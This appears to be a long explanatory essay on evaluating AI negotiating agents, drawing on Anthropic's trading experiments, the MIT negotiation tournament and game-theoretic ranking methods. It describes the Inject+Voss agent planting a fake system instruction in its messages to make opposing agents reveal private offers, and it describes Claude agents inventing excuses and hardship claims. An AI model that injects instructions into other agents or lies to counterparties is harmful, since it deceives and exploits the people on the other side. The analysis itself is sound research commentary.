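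The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what they did not know about their principals. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news article, says the experiment involved 201 employees and reports the main comparisons. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to make sure everyone went home with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet being ruthless added only 0.02 points, while running on Opus instead of Haiku added 0.12, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish report.

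According to Clubic, the score behind these two differences came from the ranking Claude drew up for each person. If so, the reruns show which agents were better at getting the books Claude thought people wanted. This is worth measuring because it separates trading skill from understanding of the principal, but it doesn't measure the principal's gain. An agent that misunderstands its principal, and is scored against the same misunderstanding, can get a perfect score for obtaining the wrong book.

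An evaluator can avoid this by replaying each situation with two versions of the delegate, one that has only the interview and one that has the principal's complete ranking, and scoring both against that ranking. Suppose the first scores 0.50 and the second 0.70, while a stronger model with only the interview scores 0.55. Missing information then lowers the score by 0.20 and the weaker model lowers it by 0.05, so the principal should try a longer interview before paying for a better model. The result would agree with what Pan and colleagues found when they let delegates consult a user during the negotiation. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest a similar safeguard. Stockbrokers in the United States must pass licensing exams, and AI agents might need an equivalent certificate, along with a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

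Claude models were on both sides of every deal in both experiments. The figures therefore describe only how Claude models trade with each other, and the ranking of instructions in particular may not hold against other opponents. The MIT competition behind *Advancing AI Negotiations* involved more than 180,000 negotiations between entrants' agents. Realtid reports that warm and empathetic agents consistently did better there than cold and ruthless ones.

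### Scoring the same negotiations under several sets of wishes

Longer interviews reveal more of what the principal wants, but never all of it. The evaluator can therefore list several utility functions that fit what she has said, score the same replays under each, and report whether the ranking of policies changes. This takes little extra work because the negotiations have already been run, provided the evaluator kept the full terms of every deal.

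Suppose a negotiation covers price and delivery, and each policy's result on an issue is the share it won of the possible range. Policy A wins 0.7 on price and 0.3 on delivery. Policy B wins 0.5 and 0.6. If w is the weight on price and 1 − w the weight on delivery, the scores are

A: 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4w

B: 0.5w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.1w

and A is better only if w is above 0.6.

Few people could say whether their weight on price is above 0.6, and the number means nothing without the ranges for price and time. In the camera sale, the price range is $40. Suppose the buyer could collect the camera at any time in the next ten days, and the seller wants it gone as soon as possible. Policy A then earns her $28 above her limit and takes seven days on average, while policy B earns $20 and takes four. She gets $8 more from A for waiting three more days, so A is the better choice if she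 minds a day's delay less than losing $2.67. This threshold is equivalent to w = 0.6, but she can judge it directly.

A third policy can change the picture. Policy C wins 0.6 on price and 0.5 on delivery, so it leads on neither issue.

| Weight on price | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.42 | **0.57** | 0.53 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.545 | **0.555** |
| 0.80 | **0.62** | 0.52 | 0.58 |

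C is the best choice for weights between 0.5 and about 0.67. If the evaluator knows only that the weight is between 0.3 and 0.8, C is also the safest, because it never falls more than 0.04 behind the best policy, whereas A can fall 0.15 behind and B 0.10. Choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall is called *minimax regret*. This rule is cautious, and a principal who is fairly sure that she cares mostly about price should choose A instead.

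The thresholds are estimates too. If the gaps between A and B on price and on delivery each have a standard error of 0.02, and the errors are independent, the weight at which A overtakes B could be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.66. For a principal whose weight falls in that range, the two policies are too close to tell apart with the episodes available.

Weighted sums also can't express every wish. If the seller must have the camera gone by Friday, five days from now, a Saturday delivery is worth nothing to her, and the average delivery time doesn't show how often a policy meets the deadline. Policy B's four-day average could mean four days every time, which always meets the deadline, or one day in half the sales and seven in the rest, which misses it half the time. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to apply the deadline to each episode before averaging.

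This method has two weaknesses. First, it changes the scoring but keeps the delegate's instructions the same. If the seller tells her delegate about Friday, it will bargain differently, and the evaluator has to run it again. Second, the evaluator chooses the list of utility functions. A very odd function can overturn almost any ranking, so "the ranking holds" means only that it holds for the wishes someone thought plausible. If the list omits a wish, as it probably would have omitted "I already own this snowboard", the ranking can hold under every function and still be wrong. Reading a few of the interviews alongside the deals is likely to catch more of these omissions than adding more weights.

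### Rare losses and principals who bargain once

Suppose the evaluator measures outcomes in dollars. A steady delegate gets the camera seller $20 above her limit every time. A riskier one gets her $22 above it in 98 per cent of sales, but in the other 2 per cent it hands the camera to a buyer whose payment never clears, and she loses something worth $60 to her. The riskier delegate ranks first because its average is 0.98 × $22 − 0.02 × $60 = $20.36.

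For a shop that sells a thousand cameras, this ranking is probably right. The riskier delegate will earn about $360 more in total, and the shop can absorb the loss of about twenty cameras. The woman is selling only one camera, so her choice is between a certain $20 and another $2 with a 2 per cent chance of losing the camera.

Expected utility applies even to someone who bargains only once, as long as the utility reflects how much each outcome matters to that person. The mistake here is using dollars as the utility. A common alternative is the logarithm of what a person owns, under which a dollar matters more to someone who has less. On that rule, the seller should choose the steady delegate if everything she owns, including the camera, is worth less than about $215, and the riskier one if it is worth more. So even when the dollar averages are close, the better choice can depend on the principal's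 wealth, and the evaluator can add a few such utility functions to the list of plausible wishes.

The evaluator should also report the bad outcomes directly, for example by giving the average of the worst 5 per cent of episodes. For the steady delegate this is $20. For the riskier one it is a loss of $10.80, averaged over the 2 per cent of episodes in which the camera is lost and 3 per cent that are ordinary sales. These figures let a seller see the difference in risk between the two delegates, whose overall averages are only 36 cents apart.

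Rare failures are hard to measure because few turn up in a test. If no failure occurs in n episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence, so after 400 episodes without a failure the rate could still be one in 133 sales. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of one losing deal in 600 for one model. At that rate, an evaluator who ran only 400 episodes with an empty bargaining zone would have had about an even chance of seeing no losing deals and reporting a perfect record.

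An evaluator can measure rare failures with fewer episodes by testing the dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. If one buyer in a hundred is a fraud, an ordinary sample of 400 episodes includes only about four of them. The evaluator can instead run 200 episodes against fraudulent buyers alone. If the delegate loses the camera in 30 of these, it fails with 15 per cent of fraudulent buyers, and so would lose the camera to fraud in about one sale in 670. This estimate depends on knowing how common fraud is and on simulating the right kinds of fraud. One of the most effective agents in the MIT competition hid instructions in its messages that induced the opposing agent to give up private information. A test whose buyers all bargain politely would not detect a delegate's weakness to that trick.

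### Limits on conduct

A delegate that invents a rival bidder may well get a better price. The evaluator could deduct, say, $5 from the score for every lie, but a delegate that gains $6 from each lie would still come out ahead. With a $50 penalty, or any finite penalty, lying would be profitable whenever enough money is at stake. The buyer also bears most of the harm from the lies, and the principal's utility does not include the buyer's interests.

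Honesty should therefore be assessed alongside the score. The evaluator checks the transcripts for breaches, excludes any policy that breaks the rules more often than an agreed limit, and ranks the rest by what they win. Agency law is similar. In France, as Clubic explains, someone acting under another person's mandate may do nothing outside its terms, however profitable, although an AI agent is not a person and no settled legal framework covers it yet.

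A single score makes policies easier to compare, but its penalty for breaches lets a large enough gain offset a lie. A strict limit on breaches might exclude a policy with one breach in 400 episodes and pass another that has the same true breach rate but no observed breaches. Sampling also can't verify a limit of zero. These problems are good reasons to set the limit with sampling error in mind and to read more transcripts.

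Keeping conduct separate from the score also lets the principal see how much kindness reduces that score. In Project Swap, the instruction to look after everyone lowered the score of an agent's own principal by about 0.02 points, a sixth of the difference between the two models. The man who wanted his colleagues to think him nice might accept that loss.

It can be hard to decide whether an agent's false statement counts as a breach. In Project Deal, an agent arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog falsely said its reply was late because it had been busy moving into a new home. This was harmless, but the same habit could produce a false deadline in a price negotiation, and Anthropic cites such inventions as a risk for real deployments without further safeguards. Another agent, which a participant had asked to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, was haggling over a folding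 bike when it pleaded that it had walked until its boots had holes in them. The price fell from $75 to $65. Read literally, the plea was a false claim of hardship, which colleagues in the same office would have taken as a joke but a stranger might not have.

A grader needs written rules to judge cases consistently when the principal's wishes are only partly known. Anthropic appears to be working on some. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relays a Financial Times report that the company has been consulting law firms about "negotiating norms", including how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome, and how often an agent should go back to its user for guidance. Another idea under consideration is a digitally signed document stating the user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent must follow. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper. An evaluator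 could start from the objectives in such a document when listing utility functions, and check every transcript for breaches of its rules.

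## What do other AI agents as counterparts measure, and how does their mix change the ranking?

An evaluator can have the delegate bargain against other AI agents instead of simple programs that accept or refuse offers by fixed rules. These agents hold a conversation and respond to arguments, and the evaluator still sets their limits. But the agreed price depends on both agents' policies, so the delegate's average depends on which agents the evaluator included and how often the delegate met each one.

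### Tournaments before language models

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Axelrod held a *round robin*, in which every program played every other, and the program with the highest average score won. Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, won the first contest against 14 entries and the second against more than 60. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, so it won by doing fairly well against nearly every other program.

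*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) shows how much a strategy's ranking depends on who else enters. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the first contest if anyone had submitted it. It was entered in the second and finished 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its tolerance of single defections. Axelrod also recalculated the second contest with six different mixes of opponents. Tit for Tat came first in five of them and second in the other, which is better evidence of its quality than winning a single contest.

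The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has applied the same format to bargaining since 2010. In its classic contests, programs exchanged formal bids on several issues at once, with utility functions the organisers fixed in advance. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) analysed the 2011 contest in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* and found that the strategies that adapted best to different opponents did not necessarily win. For 2027, ANAC expects to hold leagues for agents that negotiate with each other, for agents that manage a factory in a simulated supply chain, and for agents that negotiate with people.

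### Warm and ruthless agents in the MIT competition

The largest contest of this kind between language models is the MIT-led competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that all ran on the same model, and the agents met in a round robin of over 180,000 negotiations. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp before submitting their prompts in February 2025. The three tournament scenarios were the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The organisers measured the value each agent claimed for itself, the value it created jointly with the other side, the impression it made on its counterpart, and its efficiency.

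The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before it made any offer. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations. It was in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for the impression it left.

An agent called Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other in the competition. According to MIT Sloan (2026), it sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from an opening bid to a best and final one, and said the other side would not see the answer. It then pressed for the terms the counterpart had revealed. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent, and because the competition's ranking also counted those ratings, it did not win the overall prize. A principal who cared only about price might have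 picked it anyway, but its advantage depended on counterparts following the instructions in its messages. Against agents that ignored them, it would have had to rely on its ordinary bargaining.

The agent named "The Art of the Deal" was told that only winning mattered, not fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it closed so few deals that it also struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals and at claiming and creating value, and its counterparts rated it well.

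The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and one of them checked a subset of the ratings. Agents with warm prompts reached more deals and did better on the main measures overall. Agents with dominant prompts won more in the deals they closed but created less joint value. The researchers found no significant interaction between the two traits, so an agent can benefit from both.

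Warmth was correlated with better results across prompts that people chose to write, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have written better ones in other respects. To show that warmth itself helps, someone would have to add it to otherwise identical prompts. The researchers compare their result with Axelrod's finding that "nice" programs did well, but the comparison is loose. Axelrod called a program nice if it never defected first, which is a rule about moves, not tone. Therapist 2.0 combined a kind tone with an instruction to extract as much as possible.

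If warmth works mainly by keeping the other side in the conversation, its value depends on how readily the other side leaves. Jared Curhan, a co-author of the study, similarly says in Walsh's article that a party with very poor alternatives may stay even if treated coldly. Zhang and colleagues' simulated counterparts leave only when an offer is beyond their limit, so they would penalize a ruthless delegate much less than the other agents in the competition did.

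### Five models as buyers and sellers

The published results of the MIT competition rank prompts against the whole field. A smaller tournament reports results for each pair of opponents, so we can see what happens when the mix changes. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes this tournament, in which five models from 2025 bargained over 600 product listings. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. A worthwhile deal was possible for 400 of the listings and impossible for the other 200. Agents made offers through a separate command instead of in their messages, so it was always clear whether a price was a binding offer.

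Their surplus shares count only completed deals, so the table below multiplies each share by the deal rate to count failures as 0. It shows the buyers' results on the 400 feasible listings:

| Buyer | o3 as seller | Gemini 2.5 Pro as seller | GPT-4.1 as seller | Gemini 2.5 Flash as seller | DeepSeek-V3 as seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
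| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The choice of seller matters about as much as the choice of buyer. As a buyer, GPT-4.1 wins 0.24 more from DeepSeek-V3 (0.43) than from o3 (0.19), while the best and worst buyers differ by 0.25 on average. The toughest seller for every buyer is o3. It opens at about three times its own limit, while the other models open at about twice theirs, and then concedes quickly enough to close 95.6 per cent of feasible deals.

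If one policy beats another against every counterpart, no mix of those counterparts can reverse their order. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the worst buyer against all five sellers, so it ranks last under any mix. The order at the top is nearly as stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats o3 as a buyer only when the seller is also Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the other four sellers were equally common, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to make up about 65 per cent of sellers to overtake o3 as a buyer.

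The ranking in the middle of the table is less certain. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than GPT-4.1 on average, but GPT-4.1 does better against Gemini 2.5 Flash and would rank above DeepSeek-V3 if Flash made up more than about 46 per cent of sellers. That reversal depends on a gap of 0.03 measured on 400 listings. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the gap has a standard error of about 0.02, or somewhat less because both buyers faced the same listings, so it may be partly due to chance.

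The ranking also depends on the role. DeepSeek-V3 is third among the buyers and last among the sellers.

The mix of counterparts can also hide a fault completely. On the 200 listings where no deal was worthwhile, GPT-4.1 as a seller agreed to a loss in 23 of its negotiations with o3 (11.5 per cent). Its average across all five buyers was 2.3 per cent, exactly a fifth of that rate, so it never sold at a loss to the other four. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 9.5 per cent of its negotiations with o3 and in none with the other buyers. If Bergemann and colleagues had left out o3, neither seller would have agreed to a loss in its 800 negotiations on these listings. When no losses appear in n negotiations, the true rate could still be about 3/n. That would have given an upper limit of 0.4 per cent, but the limit applies only to buyers like those in the test.

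### What training against one opponent achieved

Bergemann and colleagues also used their simulator to train two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. They then bargained with GPT-4.1, using reinforcement learning to earn higher rewards. The researchers tested the models at each stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which they had not used in training. The scores below again count failed negotiations as 0.

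| Model and role | Counterpart | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| | o3-mini | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| | o3-mini | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| | o3-mini | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
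| | o3-mini | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Imitation produced large gains in three of the four cases, and the gains were as large against o3-mini as against GPT-4.1. The larger model became a worse seller because it held out for better terms and closed fewer than half of the feasible deals, although its share of each completed deal rose.

The gains held against o3-mini, which was absent from training, but this is weak evidence that skill acquired against one opponent carries over to others. At the imitation stage, the models had not met GPT-4.1 either, so both opponents were unfamiliar. The models bargained with GPT-4.1 only during reinforcement learning, which erased most of the earlier gains against both opponents and taught the models hardly any skill against GPT-4.1. The fully trained model clearly beats the untrained one only when the larger model is the seller, and there the improvement is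 greater against o3-mini.

The researchers trace the problem to the reward. A model could earn up to 1 point for its share of the surplus if it closed a deal, but it got 0 both for walking away and for a deal at a loss, so it had no reason to prefer walking away from a losing deal. They suggest explicitly penalizing deals made at a loss and training against more varied opponents.

### Comparing agents with a theoretical benchmark

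A tournament shows which agents do better than others, but they could all be poor negotiators. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain study, uses game theory to set an outside standard. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand is high or low, while the seller knows only that each is equally likely. The benchmark is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which each side always makes its best reply to the other, given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs sensibly after each offer.

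Two benchmark negotiators would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. The nine models, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, took 2.98 rounds over the main set of negotiations. They reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of them and achieved 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible surplus. The delay matters only if a deal loses value over time. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, a deal in the third round is worth 0.9² = 0.81 of the same deal in the first. After the study applied its discount factors, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, the agents kept 66.2 per cent of the surplus, against 96.4 per cent for the benchmark. The researchers treat the discounted result as a stress test because a round between two AI agents takes seconds.

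The benchmark measures how much value a pair of agents wastes, independently of which other models the evaluator included. But it does not show which policy a principal should use, because an equilibrium strategy is the best reply to another equilibrium strategy, not necessarily to what real counterparts do. If real counterparts tend to improve their offers in the second and third rounds, a delegate that accepts the equilibrium offer in the first round gives up money.

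How two agents divide the surplus depends heavily on which models they use. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, buyers won on average 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen result could mean that Qwen buys well or that it sells badly, and self-play cannot separate the two. Matches between the companies' flagship models suggest that bad selling explains much of the buyers' large share. As a seller against the other companies' models, Qwen kept only 27 per cent of the surplus, while Gemini kept 48 per cent.

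### One pair of policies, two rankings

Suppose the camera seller is choosing between a firm delegate and a flexible one, and the evaluator has tested both against three types of buyer. Conceders give way when the seller holds out, matchers concede only as much as the seller does, and the third type walks away under pressure. The delegates' average shares of the surplus are below.

| | Conceders | Matchers | Buyers who walk away | Mix of 60/20/20 | Mix of 20/20/60 |
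|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm delegate | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.32 |
| Flexible delegate | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.52 | **0.48** |

The firm delegate leads by 0.08 when most counterparts are conceders and trails by 0.16 when most are buyers who walk away. The delegates' behavior is the same in both cases. Running more episodes would not settle which delegate is better, because each ranking is correct for its own population.

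In general, a policy's score is

V(π) = w₁v₁(π) + w₂v₂(π) + … + wₖvₖ(π)

where vₖ is its average against counterparts of type k and wₖ is the weight of that type. The weights add up to 1. In the example, the firm delegate's lead is 0.25 times the weight of the conceders minus 0.35 times the weight of the buyers who walk away. Matchers have no effect on it because both delegates get 0.50 from them. The firm delegate is better whenever conceders are more than 1.4 times as common as buyers who walk away. The seller may find that ratio easier to judge than any overall score, provided the evaluator reports the results for each type.

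### Choosing the weights

For a firm with records of past negotiations, observed frequencies are the natural weights. If 60 per cent of its buyers were conceders, conceders get a weight of 0.6. This assumes that future buyers will resemble past ones, and it adds sampling error that the standard error of the simulated scores leaves out. If the 60/20/20 mix comes from 200 past buyers, the firm delegate's lead of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.017 from the weights alone. With 20 buyers, the standard error is about 0.053, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

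The records also depend on how the old delegate behaved. A gentle delegate may never have pressed some buyers hard enough to learn that they would leave. If one in five of the apparent conceders would actually have left under pressure, the true mix is 48/20/32, and the firm delegate's lead shrinks from 0.08 to less than 0.01. The mix can also change after deployment, because buyers who hear that a seller's agent never moves may stop contacting it.

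Most round robins weight entrants equally, which requires no records. This amounts to assuming the delegate is equally likely to meet each entrant, although the list usually reflects who was available or signed up. With equal weights, the flexible delegate leads by 0.50 to 0.47.

Now suppose the evaluator adds two more conceders whose prompts differ from the original's by only a few words. Three of the five counterparts are then conceders, so weighting all five equally gives the 60/20/20 mix in the table. The firm delegate now leads by 0.60 to 0.52, even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about either delegate. Anyone who wants a firm policy to win could submit copies of the conceder.

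Near-duplicates are easy to include by accident, since companies release several versions of a model and entrants borrow each other's prompts. One way to find them is to look for counterparts that give similar results to every delegate. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, buyers did about equally well against o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as sellers, and about equally well against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If each of these pairs counts as one seller, the weight of DeepSeek-V3 rises from a fifth to a third. Every buyer's average then goes up by about 0.02, and the order stays the same. Copies aren't always a mistake, because if most real sellers use the same model, that model should have most of the weight.

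David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *Nash averaging* in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) to handle duplicate counterparts automatically. It treats the evaluation as a game between two imaginary players. One chooses a mix of policies to maximize the score, and the other chooses a mix of counterparts to minimize it. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its mix, and the second player's mix sets the counterparts' weights. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the most even one. An exact copy of a counterpart gives the second player no new options, so the copies share the original's weight and every policy keeps its score.

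The drawback is that the weights reflect an adversary's choices and ignore how common each counterpart is. In the example, the second player puts all the weight on buyers who walk away, because neither delegate can get more than 0.45 from them. The firm delegate then scores 0.10 and the flexible one 0.45. If the population also included a broken simulator that never agreed to anything, the second player would put all the weight on it, and both delegates would score 0.

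The evaluator can avoid this by using minimax regret here too, so that the second player maximizes the shortfall. A buyer who never agrees then has no influence, because every policy does equally well against it. The weights in the example become 58 per cent conceders and 42 per cent buyers who walk away, and both delegates score 0.51. Nash averaging gives the same score to every policy in the first player's mix, so ties like this are normal. It can therefore identify policies that are hard to beat, but it doesn't show which of them a particular principal should choose.

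*Empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which Michael Wellman and others developed, estimates what mix of agents there would be if principals chose their delegates by results. The evaluator simulates every pairing, tabulates both sides' average payoffs, and looks for a mix in which no principal would gain by switching policies. Among the five models that Bergemann and colleagues studied, o3 does best as a seller against every buyer, so every seller would choose it. The best buyer against o3 is also o3, so every buyer would choose it too. A principal who picked o3 for its average of 0.46 as a buyer would end up with 0.32, because the weaker sellers that raised the average would no longer be in use.

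A lasting mixture of delegates is also possible. Suppose two firm delegates usually deadlock and win 0.10 each, two flexible ones win 0.50 each, and when a firm one meets a flexible one, the firm one wins 0.70 and the flexible one 0.25. If x is the proportion of firm delegates, a firm one earns 0.70 − 0.60x on average and a flexible one earns 0.50 − 0.25x. The two are equal when x is about 0.57. Below that, principals gain by switching to the firm delegate, and above it they gain by switching to the flexible one. At the balance point everyone earns about 0.36 on average, less than the 0.50 they would each get if everyone used the flexible delegate.

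This approach makes sense if the delegate will mostly meet other AI agents whose owners compare scores and change models often. It assumes that the owners all choose from the same list of policies, and adding one new policy can overturn the result. The equilibrium is of little use to someone selling a camera to human buyers.

The simplest rule is the worst case, which gives each policy its lowest score against any type of counterpart. The flexible delegate gets 0.45 and the firm one 0.10. This rule suits a principal who has no idea whom she will meet and for whom a bad result would be very harmful, but a single strange counterpart can decide the whole ranking, even if it is rare.

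Sampling error also makes worst-case scores too low. Suppose a policy's true average is 0.50 against each of ten types, and the evaluator runs 100 episodes against each, giving each estimate a standard error of 0.03. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.45 on average, because taking the minimum selects the estimate that sampling error lowered most. An equally skilled policy tested against thirty types would have a worst-case score of about 0.44. The evaluator can remove this bias by using one set of episodes to find the hardest type and a fresh set to measure the score against it.

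## Do simulated counterparts behave like people?

The woman with the camera will mostly sell to people, so a score from simulated buyers helps her only if they resemble real ones in the ways that affect her result. A simulated buyer has *realistic moves* if its individual messages and offers look like a person's. It has *realistic endings* if its negotiations lead to deals at similar prices to people's and to walk-aways about as often. It gives a *realistic ranking* if it puts delegates in the same order as real buyers would. Moves are the easiest to check, because a reader can compare transcripts, but someone choosing a delegate needs a realistic ranking.

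Suppose real buyers have a 5 per cent chance of giving up each time they answer the seller, and simulated buyers have a 1 per cent chance. In twenty messages from each kind, a reader would expect one departure among the real buyers and probably none among the simulated ones, which is hardly enough to tell them apart. Suppose also that two delegates sell to both kinds of buyer. The slow delegate wins 0.65 of the bargaining zone if the buyer stays through ten replies, and the quick one wins 0.50 if the buyer stays through two.

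| | Buyers still there after ten replies | Slow delegate's average | Quick delegate's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real buyers | 60% | 0.39 | **0.45** |
| Simulated buyers | 90% | **0.59** | 0.49 |

A simulation can rank the wrong delegate first even if every message from the simulated buyer could pass for a person's, because small differences in behavior at each turn add up over a negotiation. They add up more for a delegate that bargains longer.

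A simulator can rank delegates correctly even when its outcomes are wrong. If a simulated buyer gives in too easily to everyone and adds 0.15 to each delegate's share, the error cancels out when two delegates are compared. The simulator orders them correctly whenever the difference between their simulated scores has the same sign as the difference between their real ones. The harmful errors are those that favor one style of bargaining.

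### Playing well and playing like a person

Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which teaches it to imitate people, and then train it further to give answers that are correct or that users prefer. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Sandro Andric of New York University distinguishes the two abilities that result. A *solver* finds the best move, while a *sampler* behaves as a range of fallible people would, which includes conceding late, misjudging who is in the stronger position and sometimes failing to agree.

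In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A solver accepts any positive amount, but people refuse about 16 per cent of offers on average, according to a 2004 study that Andric cites. This difference can change which delegate an evaluator ranks higher. Suppose the camera's seller will take no less than $60 and the buyer will pay no more than $100. One delegate always ends with a final offer of $95, and another with $80. A solver accepts both offers, so the delegates earn $35 and $20 above the seller's limit. If real buyers refuse the $95 offer half the time and the $80 offer one time in twenty, the averages are $17.50 and $19, so the second delegate does better.

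Andric tested whether language models work as samplers. In each run, five agents negotiated a regulation for up to fifteen turns. One scenario was about limits on banks' trading and involved a regulator, two banks, a trade association and a public-interest group. In another, the industry presented a united front, and a third was about emergency electricity cuts. On each turn, one agent supported, opposed, conceded, made a counter-proposal or left, and gave a short reason. The regulator decided whatever remained open at the end. A fixed rule then classified the ending, counting it as a compromise if at least two parties kept conceding through the closing turns and as a consensus if nearly everyone supported the proposal.

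Without structured notes, only 1 of 315 runs ended in agreement. None of the 135 runs that used a reasoning mode, in which the model thinks privately before it answers, reached agreement. The one success came from GPT-4.1, which has no such mode.

Reasoning did change how the failures looked. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counter-proposal on every turn of every run. By contrast, DeepSeek V3.2 agents with reasoning varied their moves in the electricity scenario, softened their positions in 93 per cent of runs and never followed the same sequence twice, yet all fifteen runs ended without agreement. Andric read the closing turns to check that the rule had not missed a deal, and in every run he found an explicit refusal of a core demand, usually the utilities' wish to recover their costs. An evaluator who measured only the variety of moves would have approved this model.

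Agreement became common when the agents kept notes on the negotiation, with 141 of 180 runs reaching a deal. Before each move, an agent updated short entries on its own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, its opponents and the open issues. The agents had to write the notes themselves. When Andric gave them a ready-made summary of who had softened and how many turns were left, they made only counter-proposals. More room to write, general-purpose notes, free-form private thinking and different temperatures didn't help either.

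*Quantal response*, a model of human error from behavioral economics, helps explain why higher temperatures fail. In its usual form, a person chooses option a with a probability proportional to e^(λu(a)), where u(a) is what the option is worth and λ is the person's precision. As λ grows, the person's choices approach a solver's. At moderate values the person makes mistakes, but mostly ones that lose little value. Temperature adds randomness to the choice of words regardless of how much value each move would lose, so it doesn't reproduce this pattern.

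Andric also ran the trading scenario with hand-coded agents and no language model. Agents that conceded as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, and agents that accepted any good-enough outcome did so in 7. Agents that never conceded always failed, as did agents that conceded only after someone else had. The second group still softened at some point in 67 per cent of runs, much as DeepSeek's agents did.

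Andric proposes a *two-sided plausibility screen*, which rejects a simulator as too uniform to be human if nearly all its negotiations fail or nearly all succeed in the same way. The screen uses confidence limits, so a few identical endings are not enough to reject a simulator. If all n runs fail, the lower 95 per cent limit on the true failure rate is n/(n + 1.96²), which is 0.80 for 15 runs and 0.97 for the 135 runs with reasoning. The notes did not produce a realistic simulator either. Gemini's agents with notes compromised so often that the lower limit on their compromise rate was 0.82, and they failed the screen because they succeeded too uniformly.

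The larger of the two failure limits is more convincing. Andric compares his scenarios with American rulemaking in which an agency negotiates with the affected parties, where the parties reach full consensus in only about a third of cases. A failure rate of 0.80 isn't very far from the roughly two-thirds failure rate there, but 0.97 is. No people played his scenarios, so he can show that the endings are implausible but not how far they are from human ones. The parties also had no payoffs, so holding out may have been reasonable if they lost nothing by leaving the decision to the regulator. The hand-coded agents prove only that agreement was possible.

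Selling a camera is also much simpler than writing a regulation. In the price-bargaining tests described earlier, language models closed nearly every feasible deal, so an evaluator running such tests should be more concerned about buyers who always agree. If every buyer agrees regardless of how the delegate treats it, a rude delegate loses no deals because of its rudeness.

### People and models in the same bargaining task

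Two studies that put people and language models in identical bargaining situations found opposite mismatches between the two, which is a good reason to check moves and endings separately.

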